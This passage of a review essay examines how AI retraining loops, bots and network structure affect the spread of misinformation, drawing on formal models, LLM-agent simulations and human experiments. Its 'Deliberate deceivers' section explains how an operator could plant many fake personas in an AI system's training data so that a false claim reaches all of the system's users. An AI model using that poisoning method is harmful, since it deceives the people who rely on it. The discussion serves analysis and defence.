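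The two-group example shows why fast retraining fails. At h = 50 and ρ = 0.5, if only the smaller group uses the AI system, the system helps only when the larger group has less than 11% of the training weight. If only the larger group uses the system, and relies on it completely, the system helps only when that group has more than 91% of the weight. No choice of training weights therefore helps in both cases.

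The threshold can be far above 0.5. For groups of 200 and 100 and any h between 5 and 50, it is about 0.984 by the paper's formulas. At that threshold, the AI system can replace at most about 1.6% of its answer in each round. If a round is a day, replacing half of the answer takes at least six weeks. A system that searches recent posts before it answers could update much too fast by this standard, even if its developer rarely retrains it.

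Slow retraining works because the AI system's answer barely changes while people converge on it. As ρ approaches 1, everyone ends up close to the first answer, which was based on people's opinions before conversation distorted them. Training weights that match group sizes are then about right, regardless of how people are linked or who uses the system.

But slow retraining also preserves a bad first answer. At h = 4, when the larger group gets 40% of the training weight, the gap is 0.7 points at ρ = 0.5 but 11.1 points at ρ = 0.9, which is worse than having no AI. The theorem therefore doesn't show that slower retraining is always better. Its test is also very strict, since it includes cases where one group relies on AI almost completely and the other hardly at all. Acemoglu and colleagues show that for any single known network and pattern of use, some training weights help at any speed.

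### One AI system or several

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a global AI system with local ones, such as a community news site or a model trained on one profession's work. This comparison involves two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one. Each local system trains only on the informed group's opinions about its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. However fast the local systems retrain, people learn more about both topics than they would without them. If one global system with a single set of training weights replaces the local systems, people learn less about at least one topic.

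Suppose the true answer on both topics is 1, and people who know nothing about a topic start at 0. With the same two groups, h = 4 and no AI, opinions settle at 0.75 on the larger group's topic and 0.25 on the smaller group's. If each group gives 20% weight to the system for its own topic and 10% to the other system, with ρ = 0.5, these results rise to 0.84 and 0.49. With a global system, the two results always add up to 1, so an improvement on one topic lowers the result on the other by the same amount.

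That trade-off depends on two assumptions. The first is that people who know nothing about a topic still report an opinion of 0, which their contacts average in as if it were evidence. The second is that the global system gives each group the same training weight on both topics. A large language model can presumably learn to rely on doctors' posts about medicine and engineers' posts about bridges, which would make it more like a set of local systems. The result is better evidence against using the same weights for every topic than against large AI systems in general.

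### When distortion grows by itself

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask whether small errors die out or grow. They track each person's distortion, e_i, which measures how far that person's beliefs are from the truth. (They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) The AI system has a distortion of its own, q. In each round,

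e_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ)[(1 − μ) α Σ_j s_ij e_j(t) + μ q(t)],

q(t + 1) = γ q(t) + (1 − γ) ē(t).

Here s_ij is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j, and ē is the average distortion across everyone. The other symbols are:

- α, the amplification, is the factor by which distortion grows as people pass it on, for example through resharing and ranking.
- μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI.
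- δ is the share of distortion that people remove by checking facts, or simply forget.
- γ is the share of its old distortion that the AI system keeps when it retrains.

Bos and Bosi show that ē and q are enough to tell whether the system is stable in the long run. Average distortion follows

ē(t + 1) = m ē(t) + b q(t), where m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and b = (1 − δ)μ.

At the borderline between decay and growth, some mix of ē and q repeats itself exactly from one round to the next. The second equation then requires q = ē, and the first requires m + b = 1, which is also the paper's condition. Below that line, distortion dies out. The system is therefore stable when

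(1 − δ)[α(1 − μ) + μ] < 1.

Retraining speed doesn't appear in this condition, although it was crucial in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. In this model, γ affects only how fast distortion grows or shrinks.

### Why more AI can make the system stable

Suppose people remove 20% of the distortion in each round (δ = 0.2) and α = 1.4. If AI supplies 20% of people's information, the left side of the condition is 0.8 × (1.12 + 0.2) = 1.056, so distortion grows. If AI supplies 50%, the left side is 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.96, so distortion dies out. With γ = 0.5, distortion eventually grows by 4.3% a round in the first case and shrinks by 2.2% a round in the second.

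More AI makes this system more stable because it replaces people, who multiply distortion by 1.4 when they pass it on, while the AI system only returns the average it has learned. The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of α and 1, so whenever α is above 1, moving weight from people to AI lowers the expression's value.

Retraining still does harm. If the AI system had a fixed distortion q and never retrained, stability would require only m < 1. With 20% of information from AI, m is 0.896, and people's average distortion would settle at about 1.5 times q. With retraining on people's views, the distortion keeps growing instead.

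A regulator in the model can filter out a share κ of the AI system's distortion before it reaches people, which multiplies b by 1 − κ. The table shows how much filtering brings the example to the edge of stability.

| Share of information from AI, μ | Left side of the condition, without filtering | Filtering needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.088 | Even complete filtering isn't enough |
| 0.2 | 1.056 | 35% |
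| 0.3 | 1.024 | 10% |
| 0.375 | 1.000 | None, but exactly on the borderline |
| 0.5 | 0.960 | None |

Bos and Bosi draw the opposite lesson for policy, arguing that if a network would be stable without AI, a larger AI share calls for stronger filtering. In such networks, the minimum filter given by their formula does rise with μ, but it never gets above zero, so no filtering is needed. With α = 1.1 and δ = 0.2, for example, it rises from −0.85 at μ = 0.2 to −0.4 at μ = 0.5. A network that is stable without AI stays stable at every value of μ, because both α and 1 are then too small to push the left side up to 1. The paper's equations therefore don't support the claim as long as δ stays fixed.

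The claim could hold if AI made people check less. Bos and Bosi add a model in which people decide how much effort to put into checking, and check less when AI supplies more of their information or makes more mistakes. If raising the AI share from 20% to 50% in the example also cut δ from 0.2 to 0.1, the left side would be 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and distortion would grow faster than before. A drop in δ below about 0.167 would cancel the benefit of the larger AI share. Whether more AI stabilizes this system therefore depends heavily on how people's checking habits respond.

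### What topology changes

In this model, who pays attention to whom has no effect on the stability threshold. Each person's attention shares add up to 1, so rearranging them changes where distortion goes but not the total amount in the long run. All the growth comes from α, which Bos and Bosi set separately. They suggest α may be higher where people have more links, so network structure could still matter through α, but they don't model how.

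Topology affects how long local differences last. In a network with strong homophily, a distortion that starts in one group takes longer to even out. With the two groups of 200 and 100, the difference between them, measured relative to the overall level of distortion, halves in just over one round at h = 4 and in about 14 rounds at h = 50. The long-run threshold is the same in both cases. Bos and Bosi find that a regulator who wants to guarantee that distortion stays under a fixed limit for a set number of rounds may need a stronger filter when homophily is higher. They derive this from an upper bound on distortion, so actual distortion isn't necessarily higher in every network with higher homophily.

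In a core-periphery network, the core has most of the influence weight, so distortions that start there matter most. This makes targeted filtering more efficient. Suppose two of ten people form the core and together hold 80% of the influence weight. A regulator that can filter 20% of everyone's AI input could instead use that capacity to filter all of the core's AI input. This would cut the AI system's effect on influence-weighted distortion by 80% instead of 20%.

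For this result, Bos and Bosi also have the AI system retrain on an average that weights people by their influence, instead of counting everyone equally as before. This assumption would fit a developer whose training data come mostly from prominent accounts. The proof doesn't apply if the data come from everyone equally.

### Fresh evidence

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people get information only at the start. If everyone also kept giving some weight to accurate new evidence, people and the AI system would eventually reach the truth, whatever the training weights, because nobody in the model is stubborn. The learning gap therefore matters most for questions people can't check, such as what a politician said in private.

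*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) makes a related argument that feedback need not amplify a model's errors. It studies models that retrain on outcomes their own predictions have changed. A stable signal is a factor in those outcomes that doesn't depend on the model. The paper shows that retraining tends to find such signals even if they are weaker than the model's own influence. In one result, retraining recovers the direction of the signal, though not necessarily its size, however strong the feedback is. This result requires that the feedback act equally in all directions and that each retraining rescale the model. The findings are reassuring only where a stable signal exists, and there may be none for a rumour that nobody can check.

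The model by Bos and Bosi includes a pull toward the truth, through δ, but amplification can overpower it only if α is above 1. Averaging beliefs can't produce such a value because, by the paper's measure, a mixture of several people's beliefs is never further from the truth than those people are on average. The paper's derivation starts from averaging, so amplification above 1 is an extra assumption. The paper justifies it by citing resharing and ranking, but these mainly increase how many people see a claim and don't necessarily make each person's belief more wrong. α therefore seems to combine reach with absorption.

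Updating is also linear in both models, so doubling an error doubles its effect. Bos and Bosi present their equation as an approximation for beliefs already close to the truth, so it can show whether small errors start to grow, but not how large they would become.

### Deliberate deceivers

Neither model includes deliberate deceivers, but the one by Acemoglu and colleagues is easy to extend to include them. Suppose an operator runs a persona that always repeats one false claim and that no real person follows. This persona has no influence in ordinary DeGroot averaging. But if the AI system's training gives any weight to the persona's posts, the persona indirectly influences everyone who uses the system, and they all eventually come to believe the claim.

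With 1% of the training weight, ρ = 0.5 and an adoption rate of 10%, halving the remaining gap would take roughly 830 rounds, or more than two years if a round is a day. New evidence would keep the claim from becoming fully accepted. An operator could speed up the process by adding many such personas to the training data, none of which would need a human audience.

### Unmeasured parameters

Neither paper estimates its parameters from data, and small differences in them can change the predictions. With δ = 0.2 and μ = 0.2, the system in Bos and Bosi is stable at α = 1.30 and unstable at α = 1.35. The papers also don't measure how much AI-written text deployed models are retrained on. That figure alone wouldn't show how strong the loop is, because people may repeat AI output in their own writing, and AI-written text may contain new information.

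## Computer simulations with bots and language-model agents

Most of the models so far are simple enough to solve with equations. Simulations can include features that make equations hard to solve when combined, such as an irregular network, rival bots and a steady supply of true evidence. Agents in older simulations follow numerical rules, while in newer ones a language model decides what each agent posts and believes. Most of the simulations below measure what agents end up believing, so they are mainly evidence about absorption.

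### Two bots on a Twitter-like network

Azzimonti and Fernandes (2018), in *Social Media Networks, Fake News, and Polarization*, built a network of 3,991 people and 87,134 one-way links. The network resembles a sample of Twitter data in its average number of followers (about 22), its clustering (0.57, compared with 0.60 in the data) and the share of links that run both ways (0.29, compared with 0.32).

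People in the model estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as how well masks work, and the true value is 0.5. Each person keeps two running totals, α for evidence that the value is high and β for evidence that it is low. Their opinion is α / (α + β). In each period they receive one true signal s, which is 1 or 0, and then move halfway toward the average totals of the contacts they hear from:

α_i(t + 1) = (1 − ω)[α_i(t) + s_i(t + 1)] + ω × (contacts' average α), with ω = 0.5.

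The rule for β is the same, with 1 − s in place of s. Each link is active in half of the periods, chosen at random.

Two bots act as stubborn sources. In every period, one adds 25 (the bots' flooding capacity, κ) to its α and nothing to its β, and the other does the opposite. About 600 people (15%) each follow one of the bots and treat it as an ordinary contact. The 15% comes from a 2019 survey in which that share of people had only a little confidence that they could spot fake news. Everyone else ignores the bots but can't tell which of their friends the bots have influenced.

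Azzimonti and Fernandes ran 1,233 simulations of 1,000 periods each, changing only who followed which bot. They measured misinformation as the average squared distance between people's opinions and the truth, which can't exceed 0.25 here. Misinformation averaged 0.08 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. Polarization, which would be 1 if people split into two equal camps at opposite extremes, also averaged 0.08 and never rose above 0.16. The average opinion in a network ended up between 0.03 and 0.97. In the worst runs, nearly everyone adopted one bot's message, although 85% of people never listened to a bot.

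When both bots were more central in the network (by PageRank), polarization rose and misinformation fell slightly, because the bots pulled opinions in opposite directions and the truth lay halfway between them. When one bot was more central than the other, opinions moved toward that bot's position. An increase of one standard deviation in this inequality raised misinformation by 0.87 standard deviations, or about 0.05, and lowered polarization by 0.75 standard deviations. A platform that removes only one of two opposing bots could therefore increase misinformation.

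Balanced bots look less harmful here than they would with a different true value. When Azzimonti and Fernandes changed the true value to 0.8, misinformation reached about 0.6 in some runs, and adding bots or followers no longer reduced it.

The average misinformation of 0.08 probably depends more on how the simulations divided the followers than on the Twitter data. The gap between the two bots' follower counts averaged 296 out of 600, about what would happen if every split were equally likely. If the average opinion in each network equalled one bot's share of the followers, misinformation would then average 1/12, or 0.083.

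True signals also have limited effect in this model. Each person receives one per period, while each bot generates 25 fake ones. Every round of averaging replaces part of people's totals with the bots' totals, so the contribution of true signals levels off while that of the bots keeps growing. The paper's equations imply that if everyone hears from a bot, directly or indirectly, opinions eventually approach what the two bots alone would produce. By contrast, outside evidence kept a fixed weight of 1 − λ in the earlier averaging formula.

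This also explains why more flooding eventually helps the bots very little. Across 10,980 runs with varied settings, raising κ from 0.5 to 25 increased misinformation by 1.1 standard deviations, but raising it from 25 to 625 added only 0.11. A higher κ mainly makes the bots win sooner.

In the model, adding bots increased polarization more than having each bot post more. Ten bots with κ = 5 send as many signals in total as two with κ = 25, but the ten bots produced about 20% more polarization. People in the model average across accounts, so five bots get more of a follower's attention than one bot that posts five times as much.

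### Listening only to like-minded people

Azzimonti and Fernandes also tried a rule under which people listen only to contacts whose opinions are within a distance d of their own. They tested d = 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, and median misinformation and polarization fell as d got smaller.

This happened because the bots soon became too extreme for most people to listen to. People who had no contacts with similar enough views relied entirely on their own true signals, which moved them toward the truth. Once this had brought their views close enough together, they listened to each other again, and by then they had better information to share.

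The result depends on the favourable assumptions that everyone keeps receiving true signals and that opinions start out evenly spread between 0 and 1. Azzimonti and Fernandes warn that the bots might do better if many people started with extreme opinions. The finding therefore doesn't show that echo chambers are generally protective. Törnberg's simulations, in which a close-knit cluster helped a false story spread, had no true signals.

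### Why a weaker bot can spread its message further

A bot can also lose influence by being too persuasive if people stop listening to those who differ from them. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs (2021) simulated 144 agents on a ring, each linked to the 12 nearest. Every agent holds three beliefs, each with three possible versions. When one agent messages another about a belief on which they differ, the chance that the receiver adopts the sender's version equals the share of beliefs they already have in common. A bot never changes its beliefs, and it starts with one that nobody else holds.

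Keijzer and Mäs varied the share of agents linked to the bot and the share of all messages it sent, each from 5% to 95%. They ran each of the 100 combinations 25 times, continuing each run until no further change was possible. According to the curve they fitted to the results, about 94% of agents end up with the bot's unique belief when both shares are 5%, and about 56% do when both are 95%.

Suppose Tariq and Sam agree on all three beliefs, and Tariq hears from the bot. If Tariq adopts only the bot's unique, false belief, he and Sam still share the other two, so Sam adopts it from him with probability 2/3. If the bot posts so often that Tariq adopts all three of its beliefs, he and Sam may have nothing in common, so Sam ignores him. Sam also can no longer remind Tariq of the false belief if Tariq drops it. When 95% of agents were linked to the bot, raising its activity reduced the share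 of agents who both had a link to it and held its belief, from 84% to 55%.

Giving the bot more links reduced total adoption less than making it more active did. When the bot sent 15% of all messages, linking it to 95% of agents instead of 5% reduced total adoption only from about 84% to 77%.

The effect also appeared on grids, in networks with one-way links, and when agents sent each message to all their contacts at once. It reversed slightly when the bot was linked only to the one-twelfth of agents with the fewest contacts, so that posting more often helped the bot. Keijzer and Mäs also moved links to random places while keeping the number of links the same. The less clustered the network became, the more agents adopted the bot's belief. In this model, one contact is enough to pass on a belief, so clustering mostly makes links redundant, as in other simple contagions.

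These results describe where beliefs end up, however long that takes. A weak bot works slowly, and interest in a news story may fade before the bot succeeds. Keijzer and Mäs call the effect a largely untested hypothesis. If it holds on real platforms, the most effective persona would post rarely and agree with its targets about most things, which would also make it hard to detect.

### Rumours among language-model agents

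*Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents* (Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, instead of numerical rules to simulate agents. Each agent had a name, age, job, personality and stated willingness to believe rumours. The random, scale-free and small-world networks had 100 agents each, and a network copied from Facebook had 168. Starting agents received four rumours, including one about a living dinosaur in Yellowstone and one that three ales a day can cure cancer. In each of 500 steps, one agent read the posts it had received, wrote a new one for all its contacts and updated its beliefs. Hu and colleagues measured the largest share of agents that believed each rumour at any point.

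Rumours spread furthest in the small-world network, where one reached 50% of agents. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the network's sparse links and moderate clustering, but the rumour may have spread further because it had fewer competing posts. The small-world network had 200 links, compared with 396 in the random network, 390 in the scale-free one and 1,656 in the Facebook one. If agents posted equally often, each received about 20 posts during a run in the small-world network, about 40 in the random and scale-free networks, and about 59 in the Facebook network. Only the random and scale-free networks are closely matched in size and number of links, and Hu and colleagues do not contrast the two.

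Hu and colleagues' tests within the scale-free network are easier to interpret, because the links stayed the same. All four rumours spread widely when they started with the best-connected agents and those agents also posted most often. When the researchers chose the starting agents and the most frequent posters at random, every rumour had limited success. Agents also mostly rejected rumours that the model could identify as false from its training. People don't have the same store of facts, so these agents may be harder to fool than people about well-documented events.

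A language model can also change a story when passing it on. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite ten news articles in chains of 30 agents. They used 21 personas, and in the main experiment all the agents in a chain had the same one. After each rewrite, a separate model checked whether the text still gave the correct answers to ten factual questions.

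The "young parent" persona lost an average of 5.5 of the ten answers across all rewrites and articles, while neutral news agencies, investigative journalists and medical experts lost fewer than two. Maurya and colleagues call an average loss of more than three answers "propaganda", but their measure counts a missing fact the same as a false one, so a short, accurate summary could score as propaganda. The experiment also used only chains, so it can't show whether hubs or shortcuts would have preserved more facts. It does support Sur and colleagues' assumption that retelling can lose accuracy at each step, at least when language models do the retelling.

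### Whether simulated people respond like real ones

These simulations are evidence about people only if the agents react as people do. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, tested this against three surveys. Two were American, on public health (486 people) and climate change (377), and one was South Korean, on the politics of the pandemic (708). Respondents rated how much they believed several false claims and how willing they were to share them. They also described their background, attitudes and the people they talked to.

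Choi and colleagues gave this information to a range of language models and asked them to answer as each respondent. The simulated answers were moderately correlated with the real ones, but they were much too predictable. The table shows results for the original prompt. Explained variance is the share of the differences in belief that the respondents' profiles could predict.

| Survey | Correlation of belief and sharing, people | Correlation of belief and sharing, simulated | Explained variance in belief, people | Explained variance in belief, simulated |
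|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.61 | 0.93 | 7% | 83% |
| Climate change | 0.42 | 0.96 | 10% | 76% |
| Pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.75 | 23% | 74% |

Choi and colleagues then removed the information about personal networks from the statistical models that predicted the answers. The predictions became noticeably worse for real people but hardly changed for simulated people, so the language models had barely used that information. Moving the network information to the end of the prompt or summarizing it as scores made little difference. The language models relied mainly on attitudes such as trust in science, possibly because their training text often links those attitudes to misinformation. Choi and colleagues found such links in a public training corpus, but they don't claim to have shown that the links caused this reliance.

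This is a particular problem for conclusions about network structure, because the pattern of links affects what people believe only to the extent that they respond to their contacts. If agents give their contacts too little weight, rearranging the links will seem to matter less than it would among people.

Real people sometimes share things they don't believe, so a false story can pass through sceptics to people who will believe it. Simulated sceptics would stop the story, because the simulation inflates the correlation between belief and sharing. The number of people a story reaches and the number who believe it therefore rise and fall together in the simulation, and a network that increases one without the other would be hard to detect.

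In threshold models, a few people who share a story after fewer of their contacts have shared it than most people need can keep it spreading. Agents whose behaviour follows closely from their profiles may vary too little to reproduce this effect, so a story could die out in a simulation when it would survive among real people.

The survey test is also limited because the language models read a description of each person's contacts, whereas agents in a network simulation read what their contacts post. Agents do seem to respond to posts over longer periods. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, studied 32,000 language-model agents on Chirper.ai, a platform like X with no human users. The similarity between connected agents' posts grew about sixfold over a year. The study is observational, so this is some evidence that the agents influenced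 each other, but not proof.

How a simulation presents contacts' posts to agents may also affect the results. *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 206 participants in a recorded discussion on Weibo, a Chinese platform, over 18 rounds. When each agent saw all its contacts' messages as an equally weighted list, the group's attitudes drifted away from the recorded ones. Xu and colleagues then ranked the messages by how prominent each sender was from the reader's position in the network, and shortened the low-ranked ones. The simulated attitudes followed the real discussion more closely, even though the network links were the same. This is only one discussion, but the result suggests that how researchers write the prompts explains some of the apparent lack of network effects in simulations.

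### Networks that agents form themselves

Researchers chose the network links in most of these simulations. When language-model agents choose whom to follow or answer, the resulting network can differ from one formed by people.

Moltbook is a forum built for AI agents. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, mapped replies among 17,417 of its accounts and compared the network with published measurements of human ones. It had about as many links as expected for a human network of its size, but attention was very concentrated, with the top 10% of accounts receiving nearly half of all incoming links. Clustering was higher than in almost all the human networks, and well-connected agents mostly interacted with poorly connected ones.

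Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied the forum's first three and a half days and found that few exchanges went both ways (reciprocity was 0.197). In that period, 93.5% of comments received no reply, and 34.1% of messages were exact copies of widely used templates. A false claim on such a forum would be unlikely to pass along a chain of replies, but it could still spread by copying.

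The contrast with people is less sharp than these figures suggest. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), another early analysis of Moltbook, points out that many human social-media networks also have limited reciprocity. Reciprocity was 0.32 in the Twitter data that Azzimonti and Fernandes used, though that figure describes follows, not replies. Hou and Ji also note that people wrote the agents' instructions, so the network's structure may reflect those instructions or the forum's design.

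Hashemi and Macy also found that Chirper.ai had an unusually large number of agents with 10 to 25 links and no clear small-world structure, although about 43% of follows were mutual, which is similar to human platforms. Political homophily was weaker among agents than among people by one measure and stronger by another. On a scale from 0 (random mixing) to 1 (complete separation), agents scored 0.13 and people scored 0.58. But links between liberals and conservatives were rarer among agents than among people, relative to what chance would produce. Simulations in which agents choose their own links therefore may not reproduce human echo chambers, and those meant to represent people should start from links recorded among people.

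## Experiments with groups of people on assigned networks

In an experiment with an assigned network, researchers decide who sees whose answers and place volunteers in the network at random, so differences in results between networks come from the links. Participants automatically see their contacts' answers, so reach is fixed in advance. The experiments measure how seeing those answers changes participants' own answers, which is close to absorption.

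### Bayes' rule or the majority

Many of these experiments use the same guessing game. Chandrasekhar and colleagues ran it with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, in 2011, and with 350 students at ITAM, a highly ranked university in Mexico City, in 2017. One bag held five yellow balls and two blue ones, and the other held the reverse. The researchers chose a bag at random and gave each of seven players a private hint about it that was right with probability 5/7. Players guessed the bag, saw their contacts' guesses and guessed again, for six rounds on average. Each player had a map of the whole network. The researchers paid villagers 20 rupees for taking part and another 100 if their guess in a randomly chosen round was correct. Students got 50 pesos and another 100 on the same terms.

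Because players can only name a colour, DeGroot averaging becomes a majority rule, in which players adopt whichever colour was more common in the last round among their contacts and themselves. A small group can then get stuck on a wrong answer if it is what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a clan, a group whose members each have more links inside it than outside. The hospital is a clan when Priya is off the air, since Omar has two contacts there and one at the football club. If Maya, Noor and Omar agree on a wrong answer and follow the majority, they will keep it forever, because Rosa can't outvote them. A Bayesian learner in Omar's place might change answers, since Rosa's later guesses contain information about what Sam and Tariq know.

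| What players did | If everyone used Bayes' rule | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed with a clan's wrong answer when Bayesian learners would have changed it | 0% | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Failed to copy a contact who saw everything they saw and more | 0% | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Followed contacts' changes after they could have worked out what most hints said | 0% | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| Estimated share of Bayesian learners | 100% | 10% | 50% |

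The estimates in the last row are imprecise. The share among students could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 86%, and the share among villagers could be zero. The clan figures are based on 74 cases in India and 33 in Mexico. The students had far more schooling than the villagers, but the two experiments also differed in country, year and supervision, so schooling may not explain the whole gap.

Network size also matters. *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026) reviews earlier experiments with three people, in which Bayes' rule fits behavior well once the model allows for random mistakes. In larger networks, the calculations soon become too hard to do in one's head.

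Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, tested whether people use what they know about the network. Groups of seven played on a star, a circle or a kite, and exactly four hints were correct each time. Some players knew only their own contacts, some knew how many contacts people had, and some saw the whole map. Under the simple majority rule, this knowledge should make no difference, but it changed how many people guessed correctly. Still, when players saw the whole map, the majority rule predicted individual guesses better than Bayes' rule did. A modified rule, which gives more weight to a player's own hint when the player's contacts are linked to each other, predicted them better still. Someone who suspected those contacts of repeating one another would do roughly the same.

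### Counting the same evidence twice

People are usually not suspicious enough of repeated information. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Corazzini and co-authors in which groups of four tried to estimate the average of their starting numbers. Players could pass on exact figures instead of crude guesses, but their final estimates still counted some of the starting numbers more than once.

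*An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) tested how a network's density affects learning. People guessed one after another, and the network determined which earlier guesses each of them saw. They learned better on sparse networks than on dense ones, even though people on dense networks saw more guesses. The extra guesses helped only when they weren't based on the same earlier guesses.

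The same paper cites work by Enke and Zimmermann showing that people count repeated information twice even in very simple settings, where the overlap between sources is built into the setup.

### Larger groups, and people who don't budge

In *Learning in Networks* (2023), Choi, Goyal and colleagues ran the game with groups of 40 at the University of Valencia. (This is not the Choi who tested simulated survey answers.) Hints were right 70% of the time. Each group played six rounds of 12 guesses. Players earned €5 for taking part, plus €3 for each round in which a randomly chosen guess was correct.

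Between 86% and 89% of guesses matched the majority rule, but players who ignored everyone and repeated their own hint would have matched it about 75% of the time. The cases where the rules disagree are more informative. When the majority of a player's contacts contradicted a better-informed contact, Bayes' rule required following the better-informed one, but Choi, Goyal and colleagues found that only about 10% of guesses did. When the majority contradicted the player's own hint, 25% to 29% of guesses followed the hint.

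Agranov and colleagues looked more closely at people who stick to their own view. They recruited 833 people, mostly at universities in the United States and Israel, and had them play in groups of 18 on seven networks. A randomly chosen guess paid $20 if it was right and $5 if it was wrong. Under both Bayes' rule and the majority rule, a player in the second round should join the majority among themselves and their contacts. Players already in that majority stayed there about 95% of the time, but those in the minority switched only about 55% of the time.

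An average match rate doesn't show this, since most players start in the majority and have nothing to change. Agranov and colleagues also tried adding random mistakes, extra weight on a player's own guess, and a mixture of Bayesian and majority-rule players, but none of these fitted the data. The estimates of 10% for villagers and 50% for students are therefore best read as showing which of two rules comes closer, not the share of people who follow each.

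Because of this reluctance, the averaging models probably overstate how fast people who start out doubting a falsehood come to believe it, and how fast people who start out believing it accept a correction.

### What hubs do to a group

Research on centralised groups goes back to the 1950s, when volunteers in cubicles passed notes through slots in the walls to solve a puzzle. According to Agranov and colleagues' review, star-shaped groups did best when one person had to collect all the pieces. Each piece of the puzzle was reliable, though, and a hub is riskier when people's information may be wrong.

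In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group, and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of calories in food. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds*, communication made estimates more accurate in the decentralised groups and less accurate in the centralised ones.

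If everyone has equal influence, plain averaging only brings a group to the average it started with, so it can't explain the improvement. A group can do better if people with good estimates give more weight to their own. Suppose a meal has 300 calories, Maya guesses 300 and Noor guesses 400. If each gives half the weight to the other's estimate, they settle at 350. If Maya keeps 90% of the weight on her own estimate while Noor keeps 50%, they settle at about 317. A hub undoes this advantage because its influence comes from its position rather than its accuracy.

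Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, argue that network structure alone does not determine whether social influence helps. They reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 participants in total and concluded that the effect also depends on the distribution of people's initial estimates (published as *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*). These estimates could reverse the effect of centralisation. For example, if 99 people correctly guess 100 and one guesses 10,100, the average is 200, but a hub chosen at random is almost certainly right, so a centralised group would beat a decentralised one.

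The bag game in Valencia allows a cleaner comparison because Choi, Goyal and colleagues used the same 24 sets of hints on every network. In each network, people watched about four others on average. One network was random, another had eight communities of five with few links between them, and the third was a ring in which everybody also watched the same three people, who watched hardly anyone. A round counted as a consensus if the group moved more than 30% of the way from its starting position to unanimity.

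| Network of 40 people | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | No consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13 rounds | 1 round | 10 rounds |
| Eight communities | 8 rounds | 0 rounds | 16 rounds |
| Ring with three hubs | 15 rounds | 5 rounds | 4 rounds |

Five wrong rounds out of 24 is about 21%. Under the majority rule, the ring's answer depends almost entirely on the three hubs, and the chance that at least two of their three hints are wrong is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. The match is closer than expected from only 24 rounds, but the mechanism is clear enough. By comparison, the chance that most of the 40 hints are wrong is well under 1%. The hubs are the kind of small, prominent group that Golub and Jackson proved can keep a crowd from being wise.

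Dividing the network into communities had the opposite effect. In that network, 52% of the five-person communities agreed completely, compared with 38% of equivalent sets of five in the random network, but different communities often disagreed with one another. Homophily prevented wrong answers from taking over but also made them persist.

The hubs in Valencia were dangerous partly because they saw so little. Agranov and colleagues let their hubs see everyone's guesses, and these networks still did badly. They did about as well as a fully connected group when the hints were weak, but did not improve when the hints got better. Hubs whose own hint was in the minority were too slow to give it up, and other players were too slow to copy a hub who disagreed with them, even though the hub had seen every first-round guess.

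In one of these networks, nine people including the hub all saw each other, and nine more saw only the hub. The researchers repeated the experiment on this network without giving the hub a hint, and told everyone that the hub had none. This eliminated more than 70% of the errors that hubs had made when their own hint was in the minority. Others also copied the hub more often. People seem to trust a well-placed source more when they know it has no stake in the answer. This helps an honest fact-checker, but presumably also a planted source that poses as neutral.

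### Planted bots

Everyone in those experiments earned more by being right, but Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019), in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, gave people conflicting goals and then added bots. Their 2,520 participants played a voting game in groups of 24, split into two parties of 12. For 240 seconds, players could change their voting intention while watching a poll of six others. If a party ended with more than 60% of the vote, its members earned $2 each and the other party's members earned 50 cents each. If neither party did, nobody earned anything. Players therefore wanted their own party to win, but preferred losing to a deadlock.

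When every poll showed three players from each party, each party won about a quarter of the games and the rest ended in deadlock. Stewart and colleagues then rearranged the links but kept every player in the same number of polls, so that no one gained influence.

A party has an advantage when less of its influence is wasted on people who are already convinced. In one arrangement that fits the paper's figures, all 12 yellow players see four yellow and two purple players in their polls. Six purple players see the same mix, and the other six see only purple players. As a result, 18 of the 24 players see a yellow majority, although the parties are equal in size and everyone appears in six polls. Stewart and colleagues score each player by their own party's share of their poll, or by minus the other party's share if that is larger. The average score here is 2/3 for yellow players and 1/6 for purple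 players, which gives an "influence gap" of 0.5.

At that gap, the favoured party won more often than its opponent. It got 57% of the vote on average and as much as 67%. When both parties' members mostly saw their own side, neither party gained, and the share of games that ended in a decision fell from 55% to 15%.

The bots in the other games never changed their vote. Six of them in well-chosen positions in the network raised their party's average share of the vote to 53%, with a maximum of 63%. That shift in votes was statistically reliable, but the party's extra wins could have been due to chance. When both sides had bots, every game ended in deadlock.

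The average gain of three percentage points is small compared with the effect in the averaging models, where a single stubborn source eventually persuades everyone. But the players had only four minutes, and they had their own reason to resist. In the terms of those models, they were anchored to something besides their contacts. The deadlocks fit the prediction that opposing stubborn sources prevent agreement.

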